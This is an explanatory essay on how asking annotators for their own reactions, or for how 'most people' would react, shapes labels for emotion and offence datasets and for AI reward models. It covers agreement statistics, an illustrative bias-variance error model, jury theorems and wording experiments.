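# Asking annotators how "most people" would feel: what it does to labels for AI reward models

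## What annotators are asked and how their answers train a reward model

Companies that build AI systems pay annotators to judge text, for example by deciding whether a post is hateful, what emotion a headline conveys, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers use many such judgments to train a reward model, which learns to score AI outputs, and then use its scores to train another model, usually the chatbot itself. When a judgment depends on feeling or taste, the developer can ask for an own-reaction label, which reports how the content strikes the annotator personally, or a most-people label, which predicts how most people would react to it. The two labels often match, but they measure different things and go wrong for different reasons.

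Take the headline "Italy defeats France in World Cup Final". Katz, Singleton and Wicentowski used it in *SWAT-MP* (2007), a paper on software for detecting emotion in news headlines, and Buechel and Hahn (2017), in *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts*, took it up to show how much depends on whose emotion one has in mind. The journalist who wrote it was presumably more or less neutral. Italian and French readers may well have strong feelings about it, in opposite directions. A developer could put at least four questions to an annotator:

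1. How do you feel after reading this?
2. How would most people feel after reading it?
3. How would French people feel after reading it?
4. Does it break the rule that a headline must not give away the result of a match?

If a French annotator says that she feels disappointed, nobody can correct her. If she is asked about most people, she has to set her disappointment aside and estimate how they would feel, and her estimate can be wrong. Her answer to the question about French people is a group-prediction label, a prediction of how a named group would react (some papers call this vicarious annotation). The answer to the question about the rule doesn't depend on feelings. The headline gives the result, so it breaks the rule, and annotators in Rome and Paris should give the same answer.

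### Emotion expressed, perceived and felt

The word "feel" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the emotion a writer expresses, the emotion a reader thinks the writer has, or the reader's own emotion. Saif Mohammad illustrates this in his *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) with a tweet by Sara and a reader called Li. One can try to infer what Sara feels, what she is trying to convey, what Li thinks she feels, or what Li feels in response. In the case of the football headline, the journalist expresses little emotion and most readers perceive little, but a reader in Turin is celebrating in the street.

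The emotion a writer feels can also differ from the one they express. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026), 1,101 people submitted their own social media posts and reported both the emotion the underlying event had caused and the emotion they had expressed in the post. The main emotion differed between the two in about 10% of posts.

Small changes in wording move an annotator from one of these targets to another. Buechel and Hahn asked some annotators what emotion the author expressed, others what emotion the sentence conveyed, and others how they themselves felt after reading. Earlier instructions sometimes combined the targets. In *SemEval-2007 Task 14*, Strapparava and Mihalcea (2007) had six annotators rate headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and told them to consider both the emotional words in the headline and the overall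 feeling it invoked. An Italian annotator might rate the football headline 10 for joy if he went by the words and 90 if he went by the feeling, and nobody could tell afterwards which he had done.

Shmueli (2022), in *NLP Data Collection*, found that most existing emotion datasets record the emotion people perceive in a text, and that data on the emotion a text induces in its reader is harder to collect. A developer who wants to reuse old data to learn how users will react to a chatbot's answer will therefore mostly find labels of perceived emotion.

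### What "most people" can mean

Suppose ten people from around the world read the headline. On a scale from −3 to +3, four feel nothing (0), three are mildly pleased (+1) and three are crushed (−3). The most common label is "no reaction", but a majority, six of the ten, feel something. The average intensity is −0.6, a mild displeasure that none of them feels. Three annotators who knew exactly how all ten felt could still give three different answers to "how would most people feel?", depending on whether they were thinking of the most common label, the majority or the average.

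A large recent project shows how this plays out. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHTER*, collected nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages and defined their target as the emotion that most people think the speaker might have felt. That is a claim about what most people perceive, and it leaves open how they would react. The guidelines for annotators do not mention most people, either. They ask which emotions the text expresses and how strongly, from 0 to 3. "Most people" comes in afterwards, through arithmetic. If $A_i$ is the rating from annotator $i$ and $N$ is the number of annotators, an emotion counts as present when

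$$\#\{i : A_i \geq 1\} \geq 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i > 0.5.$$

A text passes this test whenever a majority of annotators see the emotion in it, and it can also pass when only a minority do, if they rate the emotion strongly enough. If two of five annotators rate anger at 2 and the other three see none, the average is 0.8 and the text counts as angry. If those two rate it at 1 instead, the average is 0.4 and the text does not count. Each text has from 2 annotators for Tatar to as many as 30 for English. Many of the languages have 3, so "most people" can be two people. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) used the same definition and the same rule in a public competition with more than 700 participants.

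The answer also depends on which people the question refers to. Most Italians would be happy about the headline, most French people would not, and most of humanity might not care. A most-people label estimates a population share, the fraction of a population that reacts in a given way, which is undefined until the population is specified. When the instructions don't specify one, each annotator has to assume one, and two annotators may assume different ones without anybody noticing.

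### From a comparison to a trained model

For chatbots, developers mostly collect comparisons instead of ratings of single texts. People can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure described below.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a phone notification about the World Cup final. The model writes two responses, A ("Champions! Italy are on top of the world") and B ("Italy beat France to win the World Cup"). An annotator sees both and picks one. Some labelling interfaces allow ties or record how much better the winner is. For its early Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no tie. But almost everyone then reduces the answer to a chosen response and a rejected one.

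The reward model gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number, $r(x,y)$. To connect these numbers to the annotators' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

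Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ summed over all the comparisons. If A beats B in a share $p$ of many comparisons, the best-fitting gap in scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 0.4 points when A wins 60% of the time and 2.2 points when it wins 90%.

In the last step, the chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards responses that score high. Annotators influence this step only through the scores, and the formula has no term for the question they answered. A 60% win rate for response A could mean that 60% of annotators like it better, or that 60% believe most people would like it better. The reward model fits the same gap in scores either way.

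Lambert's broader complaint about the procedure is that one number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the annotator's culture and the way the interface framed the comparison. The economic theory that would justify a single score assumes stable and consistent preferences, but people's preferences change over time and depend on framing. Companies also rarely release their labelling instructions, so outsiders often cannot tell which question annotators were asked for a given reward model.

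### Agreement and accuracy

Developers who want to know whether their labels are any good usually start with agreement, the extent to which annotators give the same label. The raw percentage misleads when one label is much more common than the others. If two annotators each call 90% of posts harmless and pick the posts at random, they will still agree on 82% of them ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Kappa corrects for this:

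$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The two annotators in the example would score 0 if they agreed on 82% of posts and 0.5 if they agreed on 91%. Cohen's kappa is used for two annotators and Fleiss' kappa for more. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance in a similar way, by comparing observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it also works with missing labels and ordered scales.

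Kappa in its usual form treats labels as unordered categories, so Buechel and Hahn advise against it for numerical ratings. A common alternative is to correlate each annotator's ratings with the average of the other annotators' ratings. Strapparava and Mihalcea did this with their six headline annotators and got correlations of 0.68 for sadness but only 0.36 for surprise.

Agreement figures can also change a lot depending on how blanks are counted. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) describes a study of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with three annotators, one of whom labelled only 184 of 1,677 sentences. The study measured agreement between annotators with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both spurious and missed labels. This annotator's F1 with one of her colleagues was 0.08 when her blanks were counted as "no emotion", and 0.39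 on the sentences she had labelled.

Accuracy, as distinct from agreement, is how close a label, or an average of labels, comes to the population's actual reaction. For example, five annotators in Milan might label sports headlines for a French newspaper. If the question is only "how would most people feel?", they might think of the people around them and all mark every Italian win over France as pleasing and every Italian defeat as upsetting. Their kappa would be 1 because they never disagree, but their accuracy would be zero because the newspaper's readers feel the reverse about every headline.

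Ohman and Koufakou warn of this possibility in general terms, and Bagdon and colleagues measured a milder version of it. They gave 1,440 of their posts to three readers each and asked the readers to work out what emotion the author had expressed. Readers matched one another with an average F1 of 0.57 and matched the author with 0.47. For joy the gap was much wider, 0.82 against 0.58, so agreement alone would have made those labels look far more accurate than they were. Taking a majority vote among the three readers raised the match with the author only to 0.48. Voting removes errors that differ from reader to reader, but these readers tended to make the same ones. Their descriptions of the event behind a post also resembled each other's more than the author's. The study compared labels with the author's own report rather than a population's reaction, so the gap may be a different size for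 most-people labels.

Cohen's kappa can measure agreement between annotators or accuracy, depending on which labels it compares. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) uses it to compare outsiders' labels with the labels that writers gave their own texts, so there it measures accuracy. The labels matched better for anger, love and sadness than for other emotions.

Collecting more labels per item does not close the gap by itself. Muhammad and colleagues measured what they call reliability by splitting the annotators at random into two halves, working out a label from each half, and counting how often the labels matched. They repeated this 1,000 times, and their datasets scored above 60%. Reliability tends to rise with the number of annotators because individual quirks cancel out, but errors that the annotators share do not, so a bigger group in Milan would only repeat those errors more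 consistently.

### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

How much annotators should disagree depends on what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive labelling. Descriptive labelling encourages annotators to be subjective, in order to survey what they believe. Prescriptive labelling discourages subjectivity and has annotators apply one belief, which the developer has written into guidelines. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech wants descriptive labels, while a platform enforcing a content policy wants prescriptive ones. The paper criticises datasets whose creators chose neither approach, because the labels neither record an interpretable range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

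They illustrated the contrast by randomly splitting 60 annotators in the UK into three groups of 20 and having them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question and instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
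| Control | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's agreement was 74%, but its kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. The low figures are partly by design, because Röttger and colleagues deliberately picked posts that earlier annotators had disagreed about. The control group's question sounded objective, yet its members agreed no more than people reporting their personal views. The control and descriptive groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Given only a one-sentence definition, the control annotators apparently fell back on their own opinions.

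The "most people" question doesn't fit neatly with either aim, and the prompts in this experiment ruled it out for both groups. The question requires annotators to think about what other people would find hateful, but the descriptive group was told to disregard that. The prescriptive group was told to disregard whether they personally found a post hateful.

Predicting how most people would feel resembles prescriptive labelling in that there is a right answer. If 70% of French adults are disappointed by the football headline, an annotator who predicted that most of them would be pleased has made a mistake, even if the headline pleased her. Two annotators who give conflicting predictions about the same population cannot both be right. When annotators instead report their own reactions, disagreement may be a value difference (a stable disagreement that comes from what people care about) or label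 noise (variation that would not recur if the same person labelled the item again). Röttger and colleagues say that one of the main difficulties with descriptive data is distinguishing genuine differences in belief from error.

But the question resembles descriptive labelling in that the right answer depends on what people feel. If the French lost interest in football, the correct label would change even though the headline stayed the same. The usual repairs for prescriptive data, clearer guidelines and an expert who settles disputes, help less here, because a guideline can define the population and "most" but can't specify how those people react. The control group also gives some reason to worry about how annotators handle a question that sounds objective and comes with little instruction. They may report their own view as most people's, an extreme case of projection (letting one's own reaction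 influence one's estimate of other people's).

The "most people" question also disadvantages minorities. When a developer asks annotators for their own reactions and takes a majority vote, the dissenting labels remain in the raw data, and someone can go back to them. When the developer asks how most people would feel, each annotator estimates the majority reaction and reports only that. If a French annotator is disappointed but correctly predicts that most people worldwide will not care, her disappointment is not recorded.

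To settle a dispute over a most-people label, a developer has to survey the people it refers to. Röttger and colleagues think that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens if not hundreds of annotators per item, far more than most datasets have. A developer who could pay for that on every item would not need annotators' predictions, so in practice developers can afford the survey only for a sample of items.

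## Why predictions of others can be more accurate than a few personal reactions

When no survey covers an item, a developer has only a few labels for it, often three. If three annotators report their own reactions, the average depends a lot on which three people the developer hired. If they predict how most people would react, each can draw on what they know about relatives, colleagues and strangers online, many of whom feel differently from them. That knowledge may be a better guide to the population than three people's own feelings. But annotators who share a mistaken belief about other people will all make the same wrong prediction, and hiring more of them won't correct it.

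A small error model shows how these two considerations trade off. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

### An error model for the two questions

Suppose a French newspaper wants to know how French adults react on average to the headline "Italy defeats France in World Cup Final", on a scale from −3 (crushed) to +3 (delighted). Call the true average $\mu$. The own-reaction label from annotator $i$ is

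$$x_i = \mu + d + v_i + e_i$$

and the most-people label from the same annotator is

$$y_i = \mu + b + \lambda(d + v_i) + u_i.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | Pool skew: the gap between the annotators' average reaction and the population's | 0 at first, then 0.4 |
| $v_i$ | How far this annotator's reaction lies from the pool's average | variance $\sigma_v^2 = 0.8$ |
| $e_i$ | Noise in the own-reaction label, such as a passing mood or a slip of the mouse | variance $\sigma_e^2 = 0.2$ |
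| $b$ | Shared misperception: an error about other people that all the annotators make | 0.2 |
| $\lambda$ | Projection: the fraction of the annotator's own deviation that ends up in the prediction | 0.5 |
| $u_i$ | Noise in the prediction, including mistakes about other people that only this annotator makes | variance $\sigma_u^2 = 0.2$ |

Suppose the true average reaction to a lost football match is −1, and an annotator has no interest in football. She feels nothing, so her own-reaction label is 0, which is 1 point too high. When asked about most people, she realises that they mind more than she does, but she adjusts only halfway, to −0.5. Like the other annotators, she also thinks people get over a lost match more easily than they do, which raises her prediction by 0.2, to −0.3. Her prediction is still 0.7 points too high, but it is closer to the true average than her own-reaction label.

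The newspaper averages the labels from $n$ annotators. The usual measure of how far such an average falls from the truth is the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Bias is the error that the annotators have in common, and averaging leaves it untouched. Variance comes from whatever differs between them. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, derive a general version for any weighted average, in which the variance also depends on how the judgments covary. If the annotators' deviations and noise are independent of each other, the covariances are zero and the errors are:

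$$\text{own reactions:}\quad d^2 + \frac{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n}$$

$$\text{predictions:}\quad (b + \lambda d)^2 + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_u^2}{n}$$

When annotators report their own reactions, the newspaper's error from their personal differences and noise shrinks as $n$ grows, but the error from the pool's skew remains. If they predict others' reactions instead, the remaining error comes from their shared misperception and whatever part of the skew they project onto others. Personal differences matter much less for predictions, because projecting half of a deviation carries over only a quarter of its variance, which reduces the variance from 0.8 to 0.2.

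| Annotators | Own reactions, no skew | Predictions, no skew | Own reactions, skew 0.4 | Predictions, skew 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.440 | 1.160 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.173 | 0.493 | 0.293 |
| 15 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.227 | 0.187 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.180 | 0.168 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

With three annotators and no skew, predictions have about half the error of annotators' own reactions. With 15 annotators, the errors are equal. With 50, predictions have more than twice the error of own reactions. Nearly all of that error comes from the shared misperception ($0.2^2 = 0.04$), which adding annotators does not reduce.

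Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its average has a lower expected squared error than a member drawn at random. The 50 predictors meet this definition, with an error of 0.048 against 0.440 for one of them alone, but the newspaper would have got a more accurate estimate by asking them about themselves. Davis-Stober and colleagues also reanalysed a real experiment on sports betting, in which researchers had biased participants' predictions by manipulating the information they saw. The crowd was not particularly accurate but still beat its individual members. Showing that an average beats single annotators is therefore a weak test of a labelling method.

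### Where the break-even point lies

Setting the two errors equal gives the number of annotators at which own reactions catch up:

$$n^* = \frac{(\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2) - (\lambda^2\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_u^2)}{(b + \lambda d)^2 - d^2}$$

With no skew, the break-even point is $0.6 / 0.04 = 15$ annotators. The formula applies when predictions have less variance and more bias than own reactions, as they do here. The result is very sensitive to the shared misperception, $b$, because it depends on $b^2$. If $b$ were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the break-even point would be 60 annotators. If it were 0.5, own reactions would be more accurate from the third annotator on. So asking about most people when labels are few is good advice only if annotators are not badly wrong about most people, and a developer can't find that out from the labels alone.

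The amount of projection matters less, within limits. If annotators set their own feelings aside completely ($\lambda = 0$), the break-even point would move to 20. If they projected completely ($\lambda = 1$), each prediction would be the annotator's own reaction plus the shared misperception, and with no skew, predictions would be less accurate than personal reactions at every $n$.

Now suppose the newspaper's annotators care less about football than French adults in general, so their average reaction is 0.4 too high. Own reactions then have a squared bias of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Predictions have a bias of $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$, so their squared bias is also 0.16. Because predictions have the smaller variance, they are more accurate at every $n$, although with 50 annotators the advantage is only 0.012. If the average reaction were 0.8 too high, the squared biases would be 0.64 for own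 reactions and 0.36 for predictions, so predictions would be much more accurate however many annotators the newspaper hired.

A skew among the annotators can also weaken the case for predictions, because they project part of it onto others. If the skew is mild (0.2) and in the same direction as the misperception, the projected part adds to the error they were already making. The squared bias is then 0.04 for own reactions and 0.09 for predictions, and the break-even point falls from 15 to 12. A skew in the opposite direction can reduce the error. If the annotators are keen fans who take the defeat harder than most ($d = -0.4$), the half of the skew that they project happens to cancel the shared misperception exactly, so predictions have no bias.

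A developer can also deal with skew in its annotator pool without asking anyone to predict others' reactions. It can recruit different annotators or give more weight to the personal reactions of annotators from underrepresented groups. This works as long as the developer knows which characteristics matter. A developer that records easy characteristics such as age and sex could still overlook an interest in football.

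Counting labels per item can also make annotators' own reactions look worse than they are. A reward model learns from many similar items at once, so individual annotators' quirks can partly cancel out even when each item has a single label, but a misperception that recurs across those items does not. The relevant $n$ for training is probably larger than the number of labels on any one item, though how much larger depends on how similar the items are.

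### The Condorcet jury theorem

Annotators often answer yes or no instead of giving a number, and the developer takes the majority answer. The classic result about majorities is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that all voters have the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be correct in a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

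The effect is strong even when individual voters are mediocre. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 3 voters is right 65% of the time, rising to 79% with 15 voters and 98% with 101. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the figures become 35%, 21% and 2%.

A developer cannot tell from the votes alone which of these situations applies. Goodin and Estlund point out in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that, under the theorem's assumptions, a 60–40 result implies that the average voter is right either 60% or 40% of the time. If 60 of 100 annotators predict that most readers would be pleased, the majority may be right because annotators are fairly good at judging other people, or wrong because they are fairly bad at it.

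The jury theorem needs a question with a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the annotators vote. It can therefore apply to "would most French adults be disappointed?", but not in the same way to "are you disappointed?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judgments of taste might express desires, or beliefs that no fact makes correct. People can, however, be wrong when they forecast what they will enjoy. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* presents a model in which consulting other people improves such forecasts, depending partly on how similar their preferences are to one's own. But an annotator who has just read a headline is reporting a reaction rather than forecasting one.

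Averaging annotators' own reactions works for the same reason opinion polls do. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws approaches the average of the group they come from. Poll respondents only have to resemble the population as a group, even if none of them is a good judge of what others think. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Annotators can provide evidence about a community's beliefs because they are good at detecting them, or simply because they belong to a representative pool. Own-reaction labels rely on the pool being representative, while most-people labels rely on annotators being good at detecting what others believe.

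Some jury theorems apply to voters who each answer a question about themselves, such as which option is in their own interest. If the collectively correct option is the one that is right for most voters, a majority vote can find it even if each voter considers only themselves. According to the encyclopedia, it is an open question whether a group finds that option more easily when people vote on what is right for themselves or on what they think is right for everyone. The choice between the two labels is very similar, and in the error model the better label depends on $n$, $b$ and $d$.

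A majority vote also discards information that the developer may need. Coyne argues that a yes-or-no result can be defensible for objective facts, on Condorcet-style reasoning, but that a percentage is more appropriate for community standards, because the developer is trying to estimate the spread of opinion. If annotators report their own reactions and 60% of a representative pool takes offence, then roughly 60% of the population does. For most-people labels, the percentage of yes votes instead measures how many annotators think a majority would take offence. If 60% of the population takes offence and every annotator knows it, all of them will answer yes to "would most people find this offensive?", and the result is 100%. A developer who wants the population share from predictions has to ask annotators to estimate that share.

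### Mixing the two questions

If the instructions are vague, some annotators may answer for themselves while others answer for most people. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects that it partly explains why agreement between annotators is often low. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff constructed an example in 1994, summarised in Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024), that shows how bad the outcome can be when people answer different questions. Option A is in the interest of 40% of voters, and option B is in the interest of the other 60%. In both groups, 80% believe that B serves the common good and 20% believe A does. B wins with 60% if everyone votes their own interest, and with 80% if everyone votes for what they believe is the common good. But suppose the people who benefit from A vote their own interest, while those who benefit from B vote for the common good as they see it. Then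 A gets all of the first 40% and a fifth of the remaining 60%, and wins with 52%.

The same arithmetic applies to labels. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer notification A, 60% prefer B, and 80% of each group correctly think most people would choose B. B wins whether annotators are clearly asked which they prefer or which most people would choose. But if the question is unclear, those who prefer A might all give their own preference while those who prefer B all predict what most people would choose. A would then win with 52%, and the reward model would learn to score A higher. That pattern is unlikely, but less extreme mixtures of the two kinds of answer would still distort the percentages.

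### How annotators come to share their errors

Annotators who work alone at home, without seeing each other's answers, usually don't satisfy Condorcet's independence condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes that never influence each other can still have common causes, such as shared evidence, a shared language and concepts, or a distraction that affects everyone. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. When researchers ask real crowds, the majority often says yes. The capital is Harrisburg, but people who have never met make the same mistake because Philadelphia is much better known.

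Stereotypes can similarly lead annotators to make the same errors when they predict how other people will react. If annotators have all picked up the idea that older readers take offence at swearing, they will tend to predict offence on the same items, including those that older readers would not find offensive.

The effect of projection depends on who the annotators are. Suppose 60% of French adults are disappointed by the headline, and every annotator assumes most people feel as they do. In a representative pool, 60% of annotators are disappointed and correctly predict that most people would be. An annotator drawn at random then has a 60% chance of being right, so the theorem applies, and the predictions amount to a poll of the annotators' own reactions. In a pool where only 40% are disappointed, each has a 40% chance of being right, and the majority vote of 101 annotators would almost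 always be wrong. Individual projection errors cancel out, but common backgrounds turn them into shared error, which is the $\lambda d$ in the model.

The theorem could instead assume only that votes are independent *given* their common causes. This is more plausible, but voters must then be better than chance under every set of circumstances, including misleading ones, and they rarely are. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a theorem with a weaker assumption, that circumstances which raise voters' accuracy above chance by a given margin are at least as common as those which lower it below chance by the same margin. The conclusion is also weaker, since large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible.

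Suppose annotators are each right 70% of the time on 90% of items. On the other 10%, a stereotype misleads them, and they are each right only 30% of the time. A single annotator is then right on 66% of all items, a majority of 3 on about 73%, and a majority of 15 on 86%. No majority of any size gets past 90%, because adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading items. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a similar result: the error rate has a floor exactly when shared circumstances can push the whole group below chance.

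A standard formula expresses the loss as an effective number of independent voters. If the errors of any two voters have correlation $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

which can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. The error model leads to a similar figure. Suppose the shared misperception is always 0.2 in size but equally likely to point up or down from item to item. With no skew, one prediction then has an error variance of 0.44, of which 0.04 is shared, so the correlation is 0.09. Fifty predictions are worth about 9 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth 11. Even a correlation that looks negligible for two annotators puts a low ceiling on what a large pool can achieve.

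Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the errors of AI judges, which some developers use in place of human annotators. Ten judges chose the better response in 1,133 pairs whose correct answers were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Better judges were not more independent. Three leading models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The figures could be quite different for people predicting other people's reactions, but the calculation is the same.

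Ignoring the correlation also makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues compared two statistical tests, one that counted every vote as a separate observation and one that counted each pair of responses as a single observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference. A developer with 15 most-people labels on each of 100 items should likewise be wary of treating them as 1,500 independent observations.

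To estimate shared errors, the paper recommends a small set of examples with trusted answers. For most-people labels, those answers can come from a population survey on a sample of items. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) offers a partial correction that needs no survey, using judges' estimates of what their peers will answer. In the analysis by Davis-Stober and colleagues, the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from the others', even if that person is somewhat less skilled. If a newspaper's annotators all find football boring, adding a fan who overestimates how much everyone cares could improve the labels more than adding another careful annotator who shares the group's bias.

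## Experiments that changed the wording of the question

In the error model, which question works better depends on quantities such as projection and shared misperception, whose values were invented. To measure them, a researcher could ask one group of annotators for their own reactions and another group how most people would feel about the same items, then compare both sets of labels with a large survey. Few experiments on wording come close to this design. Most compared other pairs of questions or checked only whether annotators agreed with each other.

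### Wordings that raise agreement

Mohammad and Turney (2013), in *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon*, paid people online to say which emotions go with which words. They asked whether a word "evokes" an emotion and whether it is "associated with" one. Annotators agreed with each other markedly more when asked about association.

Annotators agree more about which emotions a word is associated with than about which it evokes because they can answer the first question from their knowledge of the language, which most speakers share. The word "defeat" might sadden someone whose team has just lost a final and not affect her neighbour, but both know that English speakers connect defeat with sadness. Asking what a word evokes also leaves unclear whom the word is supposed to affect. Buechel and Hahn read "evokes" as a question about the reader's emotion and "associated with" as a question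 about neither the reader's nor the writer's. If they are right, the "associated with" wording measures something other than what readers feel, so its higher agreement doesn't make it a better measure of those feelings.

Buechel and Hahn then tested whole sentences. They drew 40 at random from a collection of film reviews and 40 from a mixed collection of general English. For each set they ran three surveys, one about the writer's emotion, one about the text's and one about the reader's. They recruited 80 people from English-speaking countries for each of the six surveys. For every sentence, participants rated the emotion's pleasantness, excitement and sense of control on nine-point scales. To catch careless participants, the researchers included trial questions whose answers were obvious from the instructions, and they discarded about a third of the responses as a result.

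| Wording | Reviews: correlation | Reviews: average gap | Reviews: distance from neutral | General: correlation | General: average gap | General: distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0.53 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| Text | 0.41 | 1.73 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 1.49 | 0.70 |
| Reader | 0.40 | 1.66 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

The correlation is between each participant's ratings and the average of everyone else's, and the gap is the typical difference between them in scale points. On film reviews, the writer wording produced significantly more agreement than the others by every measure. Of the other two, the text wording had a slightly higher correlation, but the reader wording had a smaller gap. On general English, the best wording was never significantly ahead of the second best.

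Buechel and Hahn concluded that asking about the writer gives better annotations overall. That follows if annotation quality is judged by agreement. But a film critic's opinion is usually plain from the review, so readers can agree about what the critic feels and still differ in how much they care. For a developer who wants to know how readers react, asking about the writer would be the wrong choice, even if it gave a higher correlation.

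The distance from neutral has a similar problem, because Buechel and Hahn calculated it from each sentence's average rating. If an Italian reader rates a headline 9 for pleasantness and a French reader rates it 1, the average is a neutral 5, although neither reader was neutral. The reader wording scored lowest on this measure in both sets of sentences. Readers may have had weaker feelings than they attributed to the writers, or strong feelings that cancelled out in the average.

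In the surveys, "the reader's perspective" meant the participant's own reaction, and no survey asked how most people would feel. The results suggest that participants agree somewhat less about their own reactions than about the writer's emotion, at least on some material, but they don't show how much participants would agree about most people's reactions. Buechel and Hahn later collected both writer and reader ratings for a corpus of about 10,000 sentences.

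### "Generally" and "personally" offensive

In *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to think about other people. For a competition for software that detects humour and offence, they collected 8,000 tweets and 2,000 jokes. Twenty Americans labelled each text, five from each of four age groups between 18 and 70. The annotators said whether the text was meant to be humorous, whether it was "generally offensive" and whether it was "personally offensive", and gave a rating from 1 to 5 after each yes. The researchers split the question about offence in two so that annotators would know which kind they meant.

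The instructions let annotators call a text generally offensive if it targeted a person or group simply for belonging to a certain group, or if they thought a large number of people were likely to be offended. The first condition is a rule about the text, as in prescriptive labelling. Only the second requires a prediction, and "a large number" can be far fewer than most. A mild joke about short people meets the first condition even if hardly anyone minds it. A gruesome joke about a plane crash targets no group but might offend millions. Both count as generally offensive, and the labels don't record the reason, so researchers can't use them to estimate what share of a population would be offended.

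The personal question didn't isolate annotators' own reactions either, because it covered texts that offended them on someone else's behalf as well as texts that offended them directly. An annotator who wasn't hurt by a joke about deaf people, but objected because she expected it to hurt deaf people, could truthfully answer yes to both questions.

Krippendorff's alpha for offence was 0.518. The competition ignored the personal answers, so this figure covers only the general question, and we can't tell from it whether thinking about other people made annotators agree more. Alpha was 0.736 for whether a text was meant to be humorous and 0.124 for how funny it was. As in the emotion studies, annotators agreed most about what the writer was doing and least about their own response. But funniness and offence are different subjects, so the gap between 0.124 and 0.518 may have nothing to do with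 the wording.

*Don't Take it Personally* (2022), a later analysis of the same data, does include the personal answers, which had a correlation of 0.60 with the answers about general offence. Projection could explain this correlation, if annotators who took offence assumed that others would too. Accurate prediction could also explain it, since a text that offends many people should score high on both questions. Researchers would need an independent measure of how many people each text offends to tell these explanations apart.

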